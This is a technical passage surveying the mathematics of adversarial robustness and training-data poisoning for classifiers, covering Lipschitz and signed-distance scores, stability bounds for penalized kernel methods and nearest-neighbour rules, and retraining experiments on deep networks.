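The accuracies from 2020 are out of date, but *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also finds that the difficulty lies in learning robust classifiers that generalize, and it stresses how much training data they need. *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI* (2021) proves a related result. For many simple classification problems, any procedure that trains ReLU networks of a fixed architecture produces a network that is either inaccurate or unstable, even though accurate and stable networks provably exist. In *The Boundaries of Verifiable Accuracy, Robustness, and Generalisation in Deep Learning* (2023), Bastounis, Gorban and colleagues describe a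 large family of tasks for which it is extremely hard to compute such a network or to verify that one has it. These results are consistent with the existence of g, but they mean that proving a smooth and accurate classifier exists may not help anyone obtain one.

### Wrong labels and overlapping classes

The existence argument fails when the same input occurs with two labels, because then r is zero. When two inputs with different labels are very close, the argument still holds but guarantees very little. *Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures* (2019) points out that a classifier with no training errors must have a large Lipschitz constant near such a pair. For example, if the scores are +1 and −1 at two points 0.01 apart, the Lipschitz constant is at least 200.

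A single wrong label harms the classifier near the mislabelled example. Suppose a "3" is labelled as a "5", and a correctly labelled "3" lies at distance 0.2 from it. The certificate of the correct example can then be no larger than 0.1, and g gives the wrong label to everything immediately around the mislabelled one. The remedy is to allow some training errors. One earlier method, which Yang and colleagues discuss, removes training examples until the remaining classes are a chosen distance apart, then builds the classifier on the rest.

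Overlap between classes is a deeper problem than mislabelling because cleaning the data can't remove it. If half of all readers would read a scrawl as a 4 and the other half as a 9, no classifier can be right every time. The most accurate classifier chooses the more likely label for each input, and a small change is enough to flip that choice near inputs where the two labels are equally likely.

Tsipras and colleagues built a well-known example of this kind in 2019. One feature matches the label except for occasional flips. Many other features each carry a faint, noisy signal, with an average of r for one class and −r for the other. A classifier that adds up the faint features is very accurate, but an attacker who can shift every feature by 2r can make the faint features of one class look exactly like those of the other. A classifier that relies on the first feature alone resists the attack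 but gets every flipped case wrong. They took this as evidence that robustness and accuracy may conflict in general. Yang and colleagues reply that the classes in the example overlap, while those in the image datasets do not. They add that the proof needs attacks as large as the distance between the class averages, while the usual attacks on images are smaller than half the distance between classes.

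The reply works for curated images of objects. It is weaker for data such as credit records, where two applicants with identical entries can have different outcomes. The classes in such data do overlap, so smoothness and accuracy conflict.

### Can a continuous score draw every boundary?

Another objection is that continuous functions cannot represent some accurate and robust decision boundaries. Barati, Safabakhsh and Rahmati (2023) argue this in *On Continuity of Robust and Accurate Classifiers*, using a theorem from complex analysis. They consider surfaces that, near each point, are the zeros of a holomorphic (complex-differentiable) function. If the surrounding domain has holes, there may be no single function that is zero on the whole surface and nowhere else.

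This is wrong as a claim about continuous functions. The distance to any closed set is continuous and is zero exactly on that set. Making the distance to the boundary positive on one side and negative on the other turns it into a score. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) uses this signed distance and shows that its sign gives back the original classifier, apart from a convention about ties on the boundary. The signed distance has Lipschitz constant 1 on the cube of all possible images, because the straight line between two differently labelled images has to cross the boundary, so their distances to the boundary add up to at most the length of the line. The surfaces in Barati and colleagues' theorem are also the wrong kind of object, because a boundary between two labels must divide the space in two. These surfaces have two real dimensions fewer than the space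 around them, so they don't divide it, just as a point doesn't divide a plane.

In their experiments, they trained one classifier on ordinary images, a second on adversarial examples that a detector had caught, and a third on both. On MNIST, the first two scored 89.0% and 90.0% on their own kind of image, while the third scored 88.6% on ordinary images and 88.0% on adversarial ones. On Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images, the third scored 2.7 points lower than the first on ordinary images and 1.1 points lower than the second on adversarial ones. In a further test with standard ReLU networks, the two separately trained classifiers also did better than the one trained on both, by a statistically significant amount.

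But the pair has two networks' worth of parameters, and something else decides which of them handles each image. The two sets of images are also disjoint by design, so a continuous function can match the first specialist on one set and the second on the other, changing gradually in between. The generalist's shortfall therefore shows only what five passes of training found. On CIFAR-10 their classifier reached only 25% accuracy, and they drew no conclusion. They concede that the question remains open until someone has a proof, but for continuous functions in general the signed distance already provides one.

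Liu and Hansen (2025), in *Do stable neural networks exist for classification problems?*, object to using the Lipschitz constant as a measure of stability. The function they want to approximate outputs labels, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant. They argue that even if a gap separates the classes, collecting more data will narrow the gap and increase the constant without limit. The constant also depends on the arbitrary numbers assigned to the classes, since coding two classes as 0 and 1000 makes it a thousand times larger than coding them as 0 and 1.

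They propose measuring "class stability" instead, which is the distance to the decision boundary added up over all inputs. They prove that, for any classification function on a closed and bounded domain and any positive distance, some network correctly labels every point farther than that distance from the boundary. They also prove that some network has class stability almost as high as the target function's and disagrees with the target only on a region of tiny volume.

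The complaint about numbering is correct, which is why a score should be judged by the ratio of its margin to its Lipschitz constant. The complaint about shrinking gaps applies if scores must have a fixed size. The score g has a constant of at most 1 on every dataset. When two examples of different classes are close together, their scores shrink but the slope doesn't change, so the certificates of distant examples don't get weaker. The two approaches measure the same thing, because class stability is the total size of the signed distance, which is a score with Lipschitz constant 1.

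A total or an average, though, doesn't show how safe individual inputs are. An average distance of 0.5 could mean that half the inputs are at distance 1 and the other half are almost on the boundary. Liu and Hansen also weight all parts of the domain by volume, and nearly all the volume of the image cube is meaningless noise. Von Berg and colleagues average over the data distribution instead.

Some people doubt that the boundaries between real categories are simple enough for smoothness to give useful robustness. The speeds and spins that make a tossed coin land heads, for instance, form thin bands that alternate with those for tails, so a tiny change in the throw can change the result. The signed distance to the boundary still exists for these bands, but it is small everywhere among them, so no accurate classifier can have a large certificate there. If real categories were like this around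 typical inputs, no accurate classifier could be robust around those inputs.

For recognizable images, the true boundary between categories can't lie so close to most images that an invisible change would cross it, because people still see a "3" after an adversarial change. The objection that smoothness conflicts with accuracy has more force for categories that nobody can judge by looking, such as whether a business will fail.

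Even when the most accurate boundary between two classes is moderately rough, the most robust boundary stays within a limited distance of it. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, compare the most accurate boundary with the one that makes the fewest errors when an attacker can move each input by up to ε. If the most accurate boundary is smooth, the two boundaries are at most a constant times ε apart. If it has corners, they are at most a constant times √ε apart.

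A rough calculation in the plane explains the square root. To first order, an attacker's extra successes are proportional to ε times the length of the boundary, so cutting off a corner to a depth h reduces them by about ε × h. It also mislabels an area of about h², where the right label is more likely than the wrong one by about h, so ordinary errors rise by about h³. The reduction exceeds the increase until h reaches about √ε. With ε = 0.01 and a constant of 1, the robust classifier would misplace a corner by 0.1 and a smooth stretch of boundary by 0.01. The constants can grow with the dimension, and the result assumes that one label becomes steadily more likely than the other with distance from the boundary. For rougher boundaries, the paper gives only a weaker estimate.

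### When pixel distance and meaning disagree

All the separations above are distances between images in a dataset. The true boundary between two classes can be much closer than half that distance. In an idealized digit image the strokes have brightness 1 and the background 0, so a "3" and the "8" made by completing its loops are at l-infinity distance 1. With just these two as examples, g keeps the label "3" for every change smaller than 0.5. An attacker who can change each pixel by at most 0.4 can dim the strokes of the "3" to 0.6 and raise the missing strokes of the "8" from 0 to 0.4. The result is an "8" with slightly uneven strokes, and g still labels it "3".

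Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tried this on people and on robust networks in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. Their automated method took an MNIST digit, found the closest training image of another class after small shifts and rotations, and moved the digit as far towards it as the limit allowed. One of the researchers also edited digits by hand under the same limits. Forty people then labelled the altered digits, mixed with untouched ones. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label. At a limit of 0.3, the automated method succeeded on 21% of digits and hand editing on 26%. At 0.4, the rates were 37% and 88%.

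They then tested a network with a certified robust accuracy of 87% at radius 0.4. On the 100 automated alterations of that size, it kept the original label 96% of the time and agreed with the people 63% of the time. On the 50 hand-made ones, it agreed with them 12% of the time. The proof behind the certificate is correct, but it protects the original label even when an alteration has made that label wrong. Ordinary test accuracy doesn't reveal the problem, because the test set contains no digits altered in this way. A classifier could rely on the number of bright pixels, for example, which is a fairly good sign of an "8" in MNIST and survives changes of 0.4, but has little to do with what makes something an 8.

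Given these results, the separation measurements support the claim that accuracy and robustness are compatible at the radii people normally test, but they don't support extending the guarantee all the way to r. The l-infinity radius of 0.49 that g could guarantee for 95% of MNIST is well into the range where people see a different digit. On CIFAR-10, half the smallest distance between classes is 0.106, or 27 grey levels out of 255, and Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier work in which changes of 25 levels reliably misled human labellers. The usual attack radius is much smaller, at 8 levels.

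A classifier can therefore be too smooth. The signed distance to the true boundary avoids this, because its radius stops where the true class changes. But that radius may be small, because pixel distance treats all directions alike. In one of Tramèr and colleagues' examples, an l2 change of 19 replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise of the same length is barely visible. A classifier certified against every change of length 19 must give the pineapple the same label as the goldfinch, and one with a smaller radius has no guarantee against the noise. A good score would be steep in the first direction and flat in the second, but a single Lipschitz constant in pixel distance sets the same limit on steepness in every direction.

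One remedy is a distance that matches meaning, under which every image is closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a distance is as hard as solving the classification problem, because it would let us classify every image by its nearest neighbour using only one labelled example per class.

The remaining, more modest option is to certify only changes too small to alter the label people would give. But in their experiments, even networks trained to resist l-infinity changes of less than 0.1 on MNIST agreed with people less often on the altered digits than an undefended network did. Certifying so small a radius doesn't mathematically require a classifier to ignore changes of 0.3 or 0.4, so this extra insensitivity came from the training. Adding shifted and rotated digits to the training set reduced the insensitivity,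 but the networks trained against large changes still did worse than the undefended one.

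## When does a classifier depend continuously on its training data?

Jacques Hadamard called a problem well-posed if it has exactly one solution and that solution changes continuously with the data. In learning, the data are the training set S and the solution is the score function f(x; S). A defence against poisoning needs the score function to change continuously with S, at a known rate. It also needs the solution to be unique. If several score functions fit S equally well, some further rule must pick one before an input has a definite score, and a small change to S may change which one it picks.

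### Why fitting the data is not enough

Many learning rules look for the score function with the smallest average loss on the training set, where the loss measures how badly a score fits a label. With labels +1 and −1, the hinge loss of a score s for a label y is max(0, 1 − ys), which is zero when s has the same sign as y and an absolute value of at least 1. Without further restrictions, minimizing a loss can violate any of Hadamard's conditions.

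A best fit may not exist. The logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−ys)), is never zero. If a linear score classifies every training point correctly, doubling its weights always lowers this loss, so no choice of weights minimises it.

When a linear model has more weights than training examples, the classifier that fits them is not unique. Suppose the only training example is the point (1, 0) with label +1. Every linear score with weights (1, c) gives it a score of exactly 1. At the new input (1, 0.1), the score is 1 + 0.1c, which is 1 for c = 0 and −1 for c = −20. Moguerza and Muñoz (2006) give a real example in *Support Vector Machines with Applications*. They classified 982 technical terms as belonging to library science or pattern recognition, based on which of 690 documents contained each term. Fisher's linear discriminant and a linear support vector machine both separated the training terms perfectly.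 On the test terms, the discriminant had an error rate of 31.4% and the support vector machine 3.0%, so the two must have disagreed on at least 28% of the test terms.

Continuity can fail even when the best fit is unique. *A Mosco sufficient condition for intrinsic stability* (Bounja, Laayouni and Sakat, 2026) gives an example that amounts to training on a single point, whose input is a small number ε and whose target score is 1. If the score is a weight times the input, the best weight is 1/ε. Moving the training input from 0.01 to −0.01 therefore changes the weight, and so the score at input 1, from 100 to −100.

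Their main result concerns convex losses with more than one best fit. They study continuity of the whole set of best fits, meaning that if a sequence of training sets approaches S, and best fits for those sets approach some function, that function must be a best fit for S. They prove that this holds if the best fits stay within a ball of fixed size and the losses Mosco-converge, which stops false minimizers from appearing in the limit. They also bound how far new best fits can be from the old ones. Suppose the loss on S exceeds its minimum by at least μ/2 times the squared distance from the set of best fits, and changing the data alters the loss by at most η anywhere in the ball. Then every new best fit lies within √(4η/μ) of some old one.

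The word "some" is a problem for a defence. If we use the one-example training set again but allow only weights between −10 and 10, the best weight is 10 for a small positive ε and −10 for a small negative ε. At ε = 0, all allowed weights are equally good. The set of best fits is continuous in the sense of the theorem, because 10 and −10 both belong to the set at ε = 0, but the score at the input 1 still jumps from 10 to −10 as ε changes from positive to negative. Bounja and colleagues discuss the positive half of this example and call its stability degenerate. Getting stable labels requires picking one fit by a method that is itself stable.

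### What a penalty buys

The usual method is to add a penalty on large score functions and minimize

average loss + λ‖f‖²,

where ‖f‖ is the norm of a kernel classifier and the penalty weight λ is a positive number fixed in advance. Support vector machines work this way, and Moguerza and Muñoz present the penalty as the step that makes their solution unique and continuous in the data. In the one-example problem with squared error and λ = 0.01, the best weight becomes ε/(ε² + λ), so it moves only from 0.99 to −0.99.

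The penalty also gives a rate, by a short argument. The loss is convex in f, and the penalty curves upwards equally in every direction, a property known as strong convexity. If f is the minimizer, any other function h therefore has a penalized loss at least λ‖h − f‖² higher. Let F be the penalized loss on the original training set, with minimizer f, and let F′ be the penalized loss after an attacker has replaced one of the n examples, with minimizer f′. Then

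F(f′) − F(f) ≥ λ‖f′ − f‖² and F′(f) − F′(f′) ≥ λ‖f′ − f‖².

Now add the two inequalities. On the left, the penalties cancel, and so do the losses on the n − 1 examples that both training sets share. Only the old example and its replacement are left, each with weight 1/n. If the slope of the loss is at most 1, the loss on an example differs between f and f′ by no more than the score does. If the kernel is at most 1, the score differs by no more than ‖f′ − f‖. The left side is therefore at most 2‖f′ − f‖/n, which gives

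2λ‖f′ − f‖² ≤ 2‖f′ − f‖/n, and so ‖f′ − f‖ ≤ 1/(λn).

Replacing one training example changes the score of every input by at most 1/(λn), whatever new example and label the attacker chooses. With λ = 0.01 and n = 10,000, the change is at most 0.01. An input with a score of 0.2 therefore keeps its label after any 19 replacements, but a twentieth might bring its score down to zero.

The general square-root bound of Bounja and colleagues would allow a shift of 0.47 for the same single replacement. That bound depends on how much the replacement changes the loss. The direct argument uses only the difference between the replacement's effects on the loss of f and the loss of f′, which shrinks as f and f′ get closer.

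A label is safe as long as the attacker replaces a smaller share of the training set than λ times the score. This limit is 0.2% in the example and 1% for a score of 1, where the hinge loss reaches zero. The guaranteed share can never exceed one half, however large λ is, because the penalty also keeps every score at or below 1/(2λ). No rule of this kind could guarantee more, because an attacker who controls half the training set can fill it with copies of the other half under opposite labels, which makes every score zero.

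The bound 1/(λn) is sometimes exact. With the hinge loss and λ above 1/2, the penalty keeps all scores below 1, so every training example gets the maximum weight. The score of x is then the sum of the labels, each multiplied by the kernel similarity between its example and x, divided by 2λn. If an attacker flips the label of an example that coincides with x, the score of x changes by exactly 1/(λn), although most replacements of a training example change it much less.

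Three practical details can void the guarantee:

- The designer has to fix λ beforehand. If software tunes λ on the poisoned data, the attacker can influence λ as well.
- The argument compares exact minimizers. A training run that stops within η of the minimum can be off by √(η/λ) at any input. With η = 0.000001 and λ = 0.01 that is 0.01, as much as one replacement, and it applies to both classifiers.
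- Many support vector machines add a constant to the score without penalizing it. If 101 training examples share the same input, 51 of them with label +1, the best constant under the hinge loss is 1. Relabelling one positive example changes it to −1.

### Stability as a theory of generalization

*Stability and Generalization* (Bousquet and Elisseeff, 2002) studies such bounds for a different purpose, to predict a classifier's error on new data from its error on the training data. It analyses several notions of stability for learning rules with penalties, including support vector machines. The strictest is uniform stability, which means that replacing any one example in any training set changes the loss on any test example by at most β (Villa, Rosasco and Poggio, 2013, *On Learnability, Complexity and Stability*). For penalized kernel methods, β is of order 1/n (see also Rakhlin, *Stability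 of Tikhonov Regularization*). When β is small, the loss on a training example is close to what it would have been if the rule had never seen that example, so training error is a fair guide to error on new data.

Since uniform stability covers every training set and every replacement, it also holds against an attacker. Much of the later theory uses weaker notions that do not. Villa and colleagues report that, for two-class problems, a family of classifiers is learnable exactly when minimizing the training error over that family is stable in a leave-one-out sense. But this stability only has to hold for most randomly drawn training sets, so an attacker can aim for one of the rare sets where it fails. It also covers only the loss on the example left out.

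### Moving every example slightly

The replacement bound is almost useless when an attacker shifts all the training inputs a little and leaves the labels alone. It treats all n examples as replaced, so it only limits the change in the classifier to 1/λ, or 100 in the running example. A useful bound has to depend on how far the examples move.

At the minimum, f is a weighted sum of the feature vectors Φ(x) of the training inputs, and each weight is proportional to the slope of the loss at that example. Moving an example changes its feature vector and also, through the score, its slope. For the logistic loss, the slope changes by at most a quarter of the change in score. Strong convexity then gives

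‖f′ − f‖ ≤ (1 + ‖f‖/4) × δ/(2λ),

where δ is the average distance that the feature vectors move.

With λ = 0.01, the norm ‖f‖ is at most 8.3, because a larger f would have a higher penalized loss than the zero function. The bound is then about 154 × δ. If inputs move by at most t and the kernel has width parameter γ = 1, δ is at most 1.41 × t for the Gaussian kernel and 1.41 × √t for the Laplace kernel. A score of 0.2 therefore cannot change sign if t is below about 0.0009 with the Gaussian kernel, or below about 0.0000008 with the Laplace kernel. If a feature map is Hölder continuous with exponent a, the scores are Hölder continuous in the training data with the same exponent.

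These figures are far smaller than the changes people usually test, partly because the bound allows for the worst case, in which all the feature vectors move in the same harmful direction.

Because δ is an average, a few large moves count no more than many small ones with the same total. The corresponding distance between training sets is the Wasserstein distance, also known as the Kantorovich distance. For two training sets of equal size, it is the smallest average distance, including differences between labels, that can be achieved by pairing each example in one set with an example in the other. A training set of 1,000 images moves by at most 0.01 if one image is replaced by another at distance 10, by at most 0.1 if every image moves by 0.1, and by at most 0.002 if one label changes from −1 to +1. In *Statistical Robustness of Kernel Learning Estimator with Respect to Data Perturbation*,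 Zhang, Xu and Sun (2024) prove a linear bound of this kind, for smooth losses, on how far the distribution of learned functions can shift when the data come from a perturbed source. *Dimensionality Reduction and Wasserstein Stability for Kernel Regression* (2022) includes a stability theorem for kernel regression and a note that the theorem extends to Hölder kernels if the distances between inputs are first raised to the power a.

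The hinge loss gives a weaker bound because its slope jumps from −1 to 0 where the loss reaches zero. The strong convexity argument gives a bound proportional to √δ, so the exponent is 1/2 for the Gaussian kernel and 1/4 for the Laplace kernel.

A small example shows that a better proof could not remove the square root. Suppose the score is linear in the plane, λ = 1/4, and the two training points, (1, 0) and (1, ε), both have label +1. The best weights are (1, 0). If the second point moves to (1 − ε²/2, ε), the best weights become (1, ε/2). With ε = 0.01, a move of 0.00005 changes the weights by 0.005, a hundred times as much. The ratio is 1/ε, so it grows without limit as the two points get closer. The best weights are continuous in the data, but no single Lipschitz constant works for all training sets.

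### When the penalty shrinks

*Qualitative Robustness of Support Vector Machines* (Hable and Christmann, 2009) proves the most general result on continuity. For any fixed λ, any bounded and continuous kernel, and any continuous convex loss whose slope in the score is bounded, such as the hinge loss, the support vector machine is unique and depends continuously on the data. Training is therefore a well-posed problem in Hadamard's sense. The theorem covers both small errors in many examples and large errors in a few. However, it gives no rate, so it cannot certify that the classifier tolerates a given number of replaced training examples.

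The robustness result assumes a fixed λ, but statisticians usually let λ shrink as the training set grows, since a fixed penalty can keep the classifier from ever fitting the finer patterns. Hable and Christmann point out that λ shrinks in every proof they know of that support vector machines reach the best possible accuracy whatever the distribution of the data. They also prove that shrinking λ to zero destroys the robustness.

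Their proof needs only two input points. Suppose all the clean examples sit at one point with target 0, so the learned function is zero everywhere. Then let a small fraction ε of the examples come from a second point, with target 1. Ignoring the second point adds an amount proportional to ε to the training objective, while fitting it adds an amount proportional to λ. However small ε is, λ eventually becomes small enough as the sample grows that fitting the second point gives the lower objective. The score there then jumps from 0 to above a fixed level, so no fraction of bad data is small enough to be harmless at every sample size.

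This is less alarming than it sounds, because the clean data had no examples at the second point. A rule that eventually learns every rare pattern in its data will also learn the patterns an attacker plants there, because the two are mathematically indistinguishable.

The bound 1/(λn) shows what shrinking λ costs. Suppose λ = 1/√n:

| Training examples | λ | Largest shift per replacement | Replacements a score of 0.2 survives | Share of the data |
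|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 19 | 0.19% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 199 | 0.02% |

With more training data, the classifier withstands a larger number of bad examples, but they make up a smaller share of the data. Whether the number or the share matters depends on the attacker. Someone who has to write each fake review by hand can add only a limited number, while someone who controls one in every thousand websites that a crawler visits can add only a limited share.

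### The nearest-neighbour rule

The stability of nearest-neighbour classification, which is trained without a penalty or minimisation, depends on how the training data change. Its score g is half the difference between an input's distances to the nearest training point in each class. If every training point moves by at most t, each of those distances changes by at most t, and so does g. An input with g = 0.2 therefore keeps its label as long as every training point moves by less than 0.2. This bound doesn't depend on the size of the training set or the number of dimensions.

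However, an attacker can flip the label the rule gives to x by adding a single training example, a copy of x with the wrong label. This works just as well against a million training examples as against ten. Relabelling the nearest neighbour of x has the same effect. Like any mislabelled example, the planted one affects only nearby inputs, but that is enough for an attacker with a single target.

Voting over several neighbours makes a classifier tolerate some planted examples. Suppose the label of x is decided by a majority of its k nearest examples, where k = 2m − 1 and the classes are A and B. The majority is A exactly when the m-th nearest example of A is closer to x than the m-th nearest example of B. Half the difference between these two distances is again a score that changes by at most t when all training points move by at most t. The most damaging way to replace b examples is to remove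 b nearby examples of A and plant b copies of x with label B. The label is still A afterwards if, in the original data, the (m + b)-th nearest example of A is closer than the (m − b)-th nearest example of B. For example, if k = 21 and 18 of the 21 votes are for A, no 7 replacements can change the label.

Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples*, show how large k should be when an attacker changes test inputs. In this setting, noisy labels do the same harm as planted ones. If 10% of labels are wrong at random, a large training set will have places where most of the k nearest examples happen to be mislabelled, and an attacker can move an input to one of them. Wang and colleagues prove that for any fixed k, wherever labels are noisy, the distance from an input to the nearest such place shrinks to zero as the training set grows.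 If k grows at least as fast as √(dn log n), where d is the number of dimensions and n is the number of training examples, the rule becomes as robust as the most accurate possible classifier.

That k is impractical, as they acknowledge. For MNIST, which has 784 dimensions and 60,000 training images, the formula gives about 23,000 neighbours even with its unknown constant set to 1. The training set has only about 6,000 images of each digit.

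Their alternative is to clean the training set and then classify with a single nearest neighbour. The cleaning first takes a vote among many neighbours of each training example. It keeps an example if its label agrees with a clear majority and the vote gives the same result for every training example nearby. It then adds back as many of the other examples as it can without leaving two differently labelled examples within a chosen distance of each other. They rejected the simpler method of keeping the largest subset with well-separated classes, because that subset can change a lot when the data change a little. Their guarantees cover only altered test inputs, but the cleaning would also remove a single wrongly labelled example planted among many confidently labelled ones.

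### Removing examples from deep networks

None of the penalty arguments apply to deep networks. A deep network's loss is not convex in its weights, so a penalty on the weights doesn't make the best fit unique. Bounja and colleagues leave non-convex losses to future work. Most of what we know about the stability of deep networks comes from retraining them on altered data.

In *Datamodels* (2022), Ilyas and colleagues asked how many CIFAR-10 training images one has to remove before a network misclassifies a given test image. Trying every subset of the 50,000 images is impossible, so they trained many networks on random subsets, up to 300,000 networks in some experiments. For each test image, they fitted a linear formula that predicts the margin of the correct class from which training images were present. The formula assigns a weight to every training image. They removed the images with the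 largest weights (10, 20, 40 and more), retrained several times at each step, and estimated how many removals bring the average margin to zero. They added 20% to this estimate to be safe.

They did this for 300 random test images. For about half of them, removing 250 or fewer chosen training images (0.5% of the training set) was enough to cause a misclassification. For a quarter it took fewer than 100, and for a fifth fewer than 40. When they retrained networks without the chosen images, the predicted misclassification occurred in over 90% of cases. These counts are upper limits, since a smaller set that their method missed might also work. The best earlier method for finding influential examples needed more than 600 removals to flip the same fifth of the images, so earlier studies would have made the networks look much more stable than they are.

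Wrong labels do more damage than missing images, because they supply evidence for the wrong answer. For half of the test images, relabelling 35 chosen training images (0.07% of the training set) flipped the prediction. With a penalized kernel classifier with λ = 0.01 and 50,000 examples, replacing any 99 examples could not flip a prediction with a score of 0.2, but its scores on photographs might not be that large.

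Each set of images is specific to one test image, so these experiments don't show that removing 250 images would ruin a network in general. An attacker would also need to know the target in advance and have access to the training set. These limits don't affect the bound K in the smoothness proposal, because K has to hold for the worst choice of examples at every input.

Networks have changed since 2022, and the experiment is now a routine test. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) removes the most influential training examples for each of 100 correctly classified test examples, retrains, and checks whether the prediction flips. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) does the same with image networks and the language model BERT, but removes only training examples from the test example's own class. Both use the test to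 compare methods of tracing a prediction back to its training data, a comparison that would be impossible if predictions hardly ever flipped.

Tracing a network's behaviour to its training data has become much more precise. Ilyas and colleagues predicted the average behaviour of many retrained networks, because two networks trained on the same data can give different answers. *MAGIC* (2025) predicts how a single trained network would have responded if random parts of its training data had been left out, and its predictions are nearly perfect for image and language models.

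## Does stability to changed training data protect against changed inputs?

Stability to changed training data protects against changed inputs for some learning rules. If a rule depends only on where the input lies relative to the training examples, then moving the input has the same effect as moving every training example by the same amount in the opposite direction. If such a rule is stable when the training examples move, it is therefore also smooth in the input. In general, neither property implies the other.

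### Moving the input or moving the data

Write S + t for the training set S with every input moved by the same vector t and every label unchanged. A learning rule commutes with shifts if

f(x + t; S + t) = f(x; S)

for all x, S and t. Nearest-neighbour classification does, because it uses only distances, which stay the same when everything moves together. So does a kernel classifier whose kernel depends only on x − x′, such as the Gaussian or Laplace kernel.

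Applying the equation to the training set S − t gives

f(x + t; S) = f(x; S − t).

Moving the test input by t therefore changes its score exactly as much as moving every training input by −t. Suppose the rule is stable, meaning that moving every training input by at most b changes any score by at most K × b. Moving the test input by t then changes its score by at most K‖t‖, so the score function has a Lipschitz constant of at most K. A Hölder bound also carries over, with the same exponent.

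The argument also covers an attacker who does both. If the input moves by a and each training input by at most b, we can shift everything back until the input is where it started. Each training input is then at most a + b from its original position, so the score changes by at most K(a + b). For the distance-based score g, K is 1, and the label holds as long as

a + b < |g(x)|.

No better guarantee is possible. If the only example of class A is at −0.8 on a line, the only example of class B is at 1.2, and the input is at 0, then g is 0.2. If the attacker moves the input 0.12 to the right and both examples 0.08 to the left, the input is at distance 1 from each and the classes tie. The shifts of 0.12 and 0.08 add up to g, so the attacker in effect has one total distance to divide between the input and the training data.

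For kernel classifiers the argument is valid but gives a looser bound than necessary. With the logistic loss, λ = 0.01 and a Gaussian kernel with γ = 1, the stability bound for moved training inputs gives K ≈ 218, while the classifier's norm already limits the Lipschitz constant to about 12. The stability bound is looser because it allows for each training input moving in its own worst direction, whereas a shift moves them all in the same direction.

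The identity also implies that some procedures for training deep networks can't be stable to small movements of their training data unless the networks they produce are smooth. A training procedure commutes with shifts if it first subtracts the training set's average image from every training and test image and keeps its random choices fixed. Suppose such a procedure produces a network that mislabels x + t, an adversarial version of x. If an attacker subtracts t from every training image, the retrained network will mislabel x itself. This is almost a trick, since the weights stay the same and only the average image changes, but it meets the definition of data poisoning. The attack doesn't work if the pipeline subtracts a fixed, precomputed average.

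### Where the two properties come apart

Without the shift property, stability to changed training data implies nothing about stability to changed inputs. For example, a rule that ignores S and always returns the score sin(1000b), where b is the brightness of the first pixel, is perfectly stable, with K = 0. But the score changes sign every 0.00314 of brightness, which is less than one grey level, so every input lies within 0.0016 of the other label. A more realistic example is a network that a company downloads and uses without further training. Changes to the company's own data cannot affect the network, but it keeps all its adversarial examples.

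Smoothness in the input doesn't give stability to changed training data either. Suppose a learning rule returns a score function h with a small Lipschitz constant if the average brightness of the training images is above 0.5, and −h otherwise. Both functions have the same Lipschitz constant, but if the average is 0.5001, darkening every training image by 0.0002 reverses every predicted label.

Requiring the rule to commute with shifts would not fix this. We could measure h from the average training image and make the switch depend on the average distance between training images, which no shift can change. The rule would then commute with shifts and be smooth in the input, but it could still jump when the training images move slightly closer together. Smoothness in the input limits the effect of moving the training images only when they all move by the same amount in the same direction.

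It also matters which changes to the training set the rule is stable to. Consider inputs with a single brightness value b, and the score

f(b; S) = average over the training examples of yᵢ cos(1000(b − bᵢ)),

where bᵢ and yᵢ are the brightness and label of example i. With 10,000 examples, replacing any one of them changes the score by at most 0.0002. Moving every training input by 0.00314, however, reverses the sign of every term and therefore of the score. This rule commutes with shifts, so moving the test input by 0.00314 has the same effect. A rule can thus be extremely stable to replacement and still be easy to fool. Nearest-neighbour classification has the opposite weakness, since it tolerates small movements of every example but not one planted example.

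### What smoothness does for the average loss

Smoothness in the input does give some protection against changed training data, whatever the learning rule, if we ask about the average loss instead of individual labels. Take any fixed score function and treat its loss as a function of the input, with the label held constant. If this function has Lipschitz constant M, moving an input by r raises its loss by at most M × r. If the examples move by e on average, the average loss therefore rises by at most M × e. This gives

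average loss on any nearby distribution ≤ training loss + e × M,

where "nearby" means within Wasserstein distance e, with label changes forbidden. M is at most the steepest slope of the loss in the score times the Lipschitz constant of the score, a product that Krishnan, Al Makdah and Pasqualetti (2020), in *Lipschitz Bounds and Provably Robust Training by Laplacian Smoothing*, use to bound the effect of attacks on inputs.

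The inequality applies to both threats. If the nearby distribution consists of attacked inputs, the inequality limits the loss under attack. If the training set is poisoned and the nearby distribution is the clean original, it limits the loss on the clean data. For example, suppose a classifier has an average hinge loss of 0.1 on poisoned images, M is 2, and the attacker moved each image by 0.05. The average loss on the originals is then at most 0.2. The hinge loss is at least 1 on every mislabelled image, so the classifier mislabels at most 20% of the originals. This guarantee doesn't require a stable learning rule, but a given input may still get a different label from the one it would have got after clean training.

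For linear scores, *Regularization via Mass Transportation* (Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani, 2017) proves that the bound is exact when the loss is convex with a bounded slope, inputs can be any vector, and labels can't change. For the hinge and logistic losses, M is then the length of the weight vector w, which is the sum of the absolute weights if movements are measured in l-infinity distance. Minimizing the worst case is therefore the same as minimizing the training loss plus the penalty e‖w‖.

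The penalty that made support vector machines stable is squared, but this one is not. For l2 distances, some squared penalty λ‖w‖² gives the same classifier, but λ must equal e/(2‖w‖) for the slopes of the two penalties to match. Because w is learned from the training data, λ depends on that data too, so the stability guarantee for a fixed λ doesn't apply.

The worst case behind the equality differs from an ordinary adversarial example because it can move a small part of an example's weight a long way. Suppose the only training example has label +1 and score 2, w has length 1, and e is 0.5. Moving the whole example by 0.5 lowers its score to 1.5, where the hinge loss is still zero. Moving 1% of its weight by 50 is the same average distance, but it gives that part a score of −48 and a loss of 49, so the average loss is 0.49. Moving smaller fractions further brings the average loss as close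 to 0.5 as we like.

Pixel values are bounded, which rules out such long moves, so the formula may overstate the danger for images. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues show that if each example has to move as a whole, the bound remains exact when, for every choice of weights, some training example already lies where the loss is steepest. For the hinge loss, this condition means that no linear score fits the training set with zero loss.

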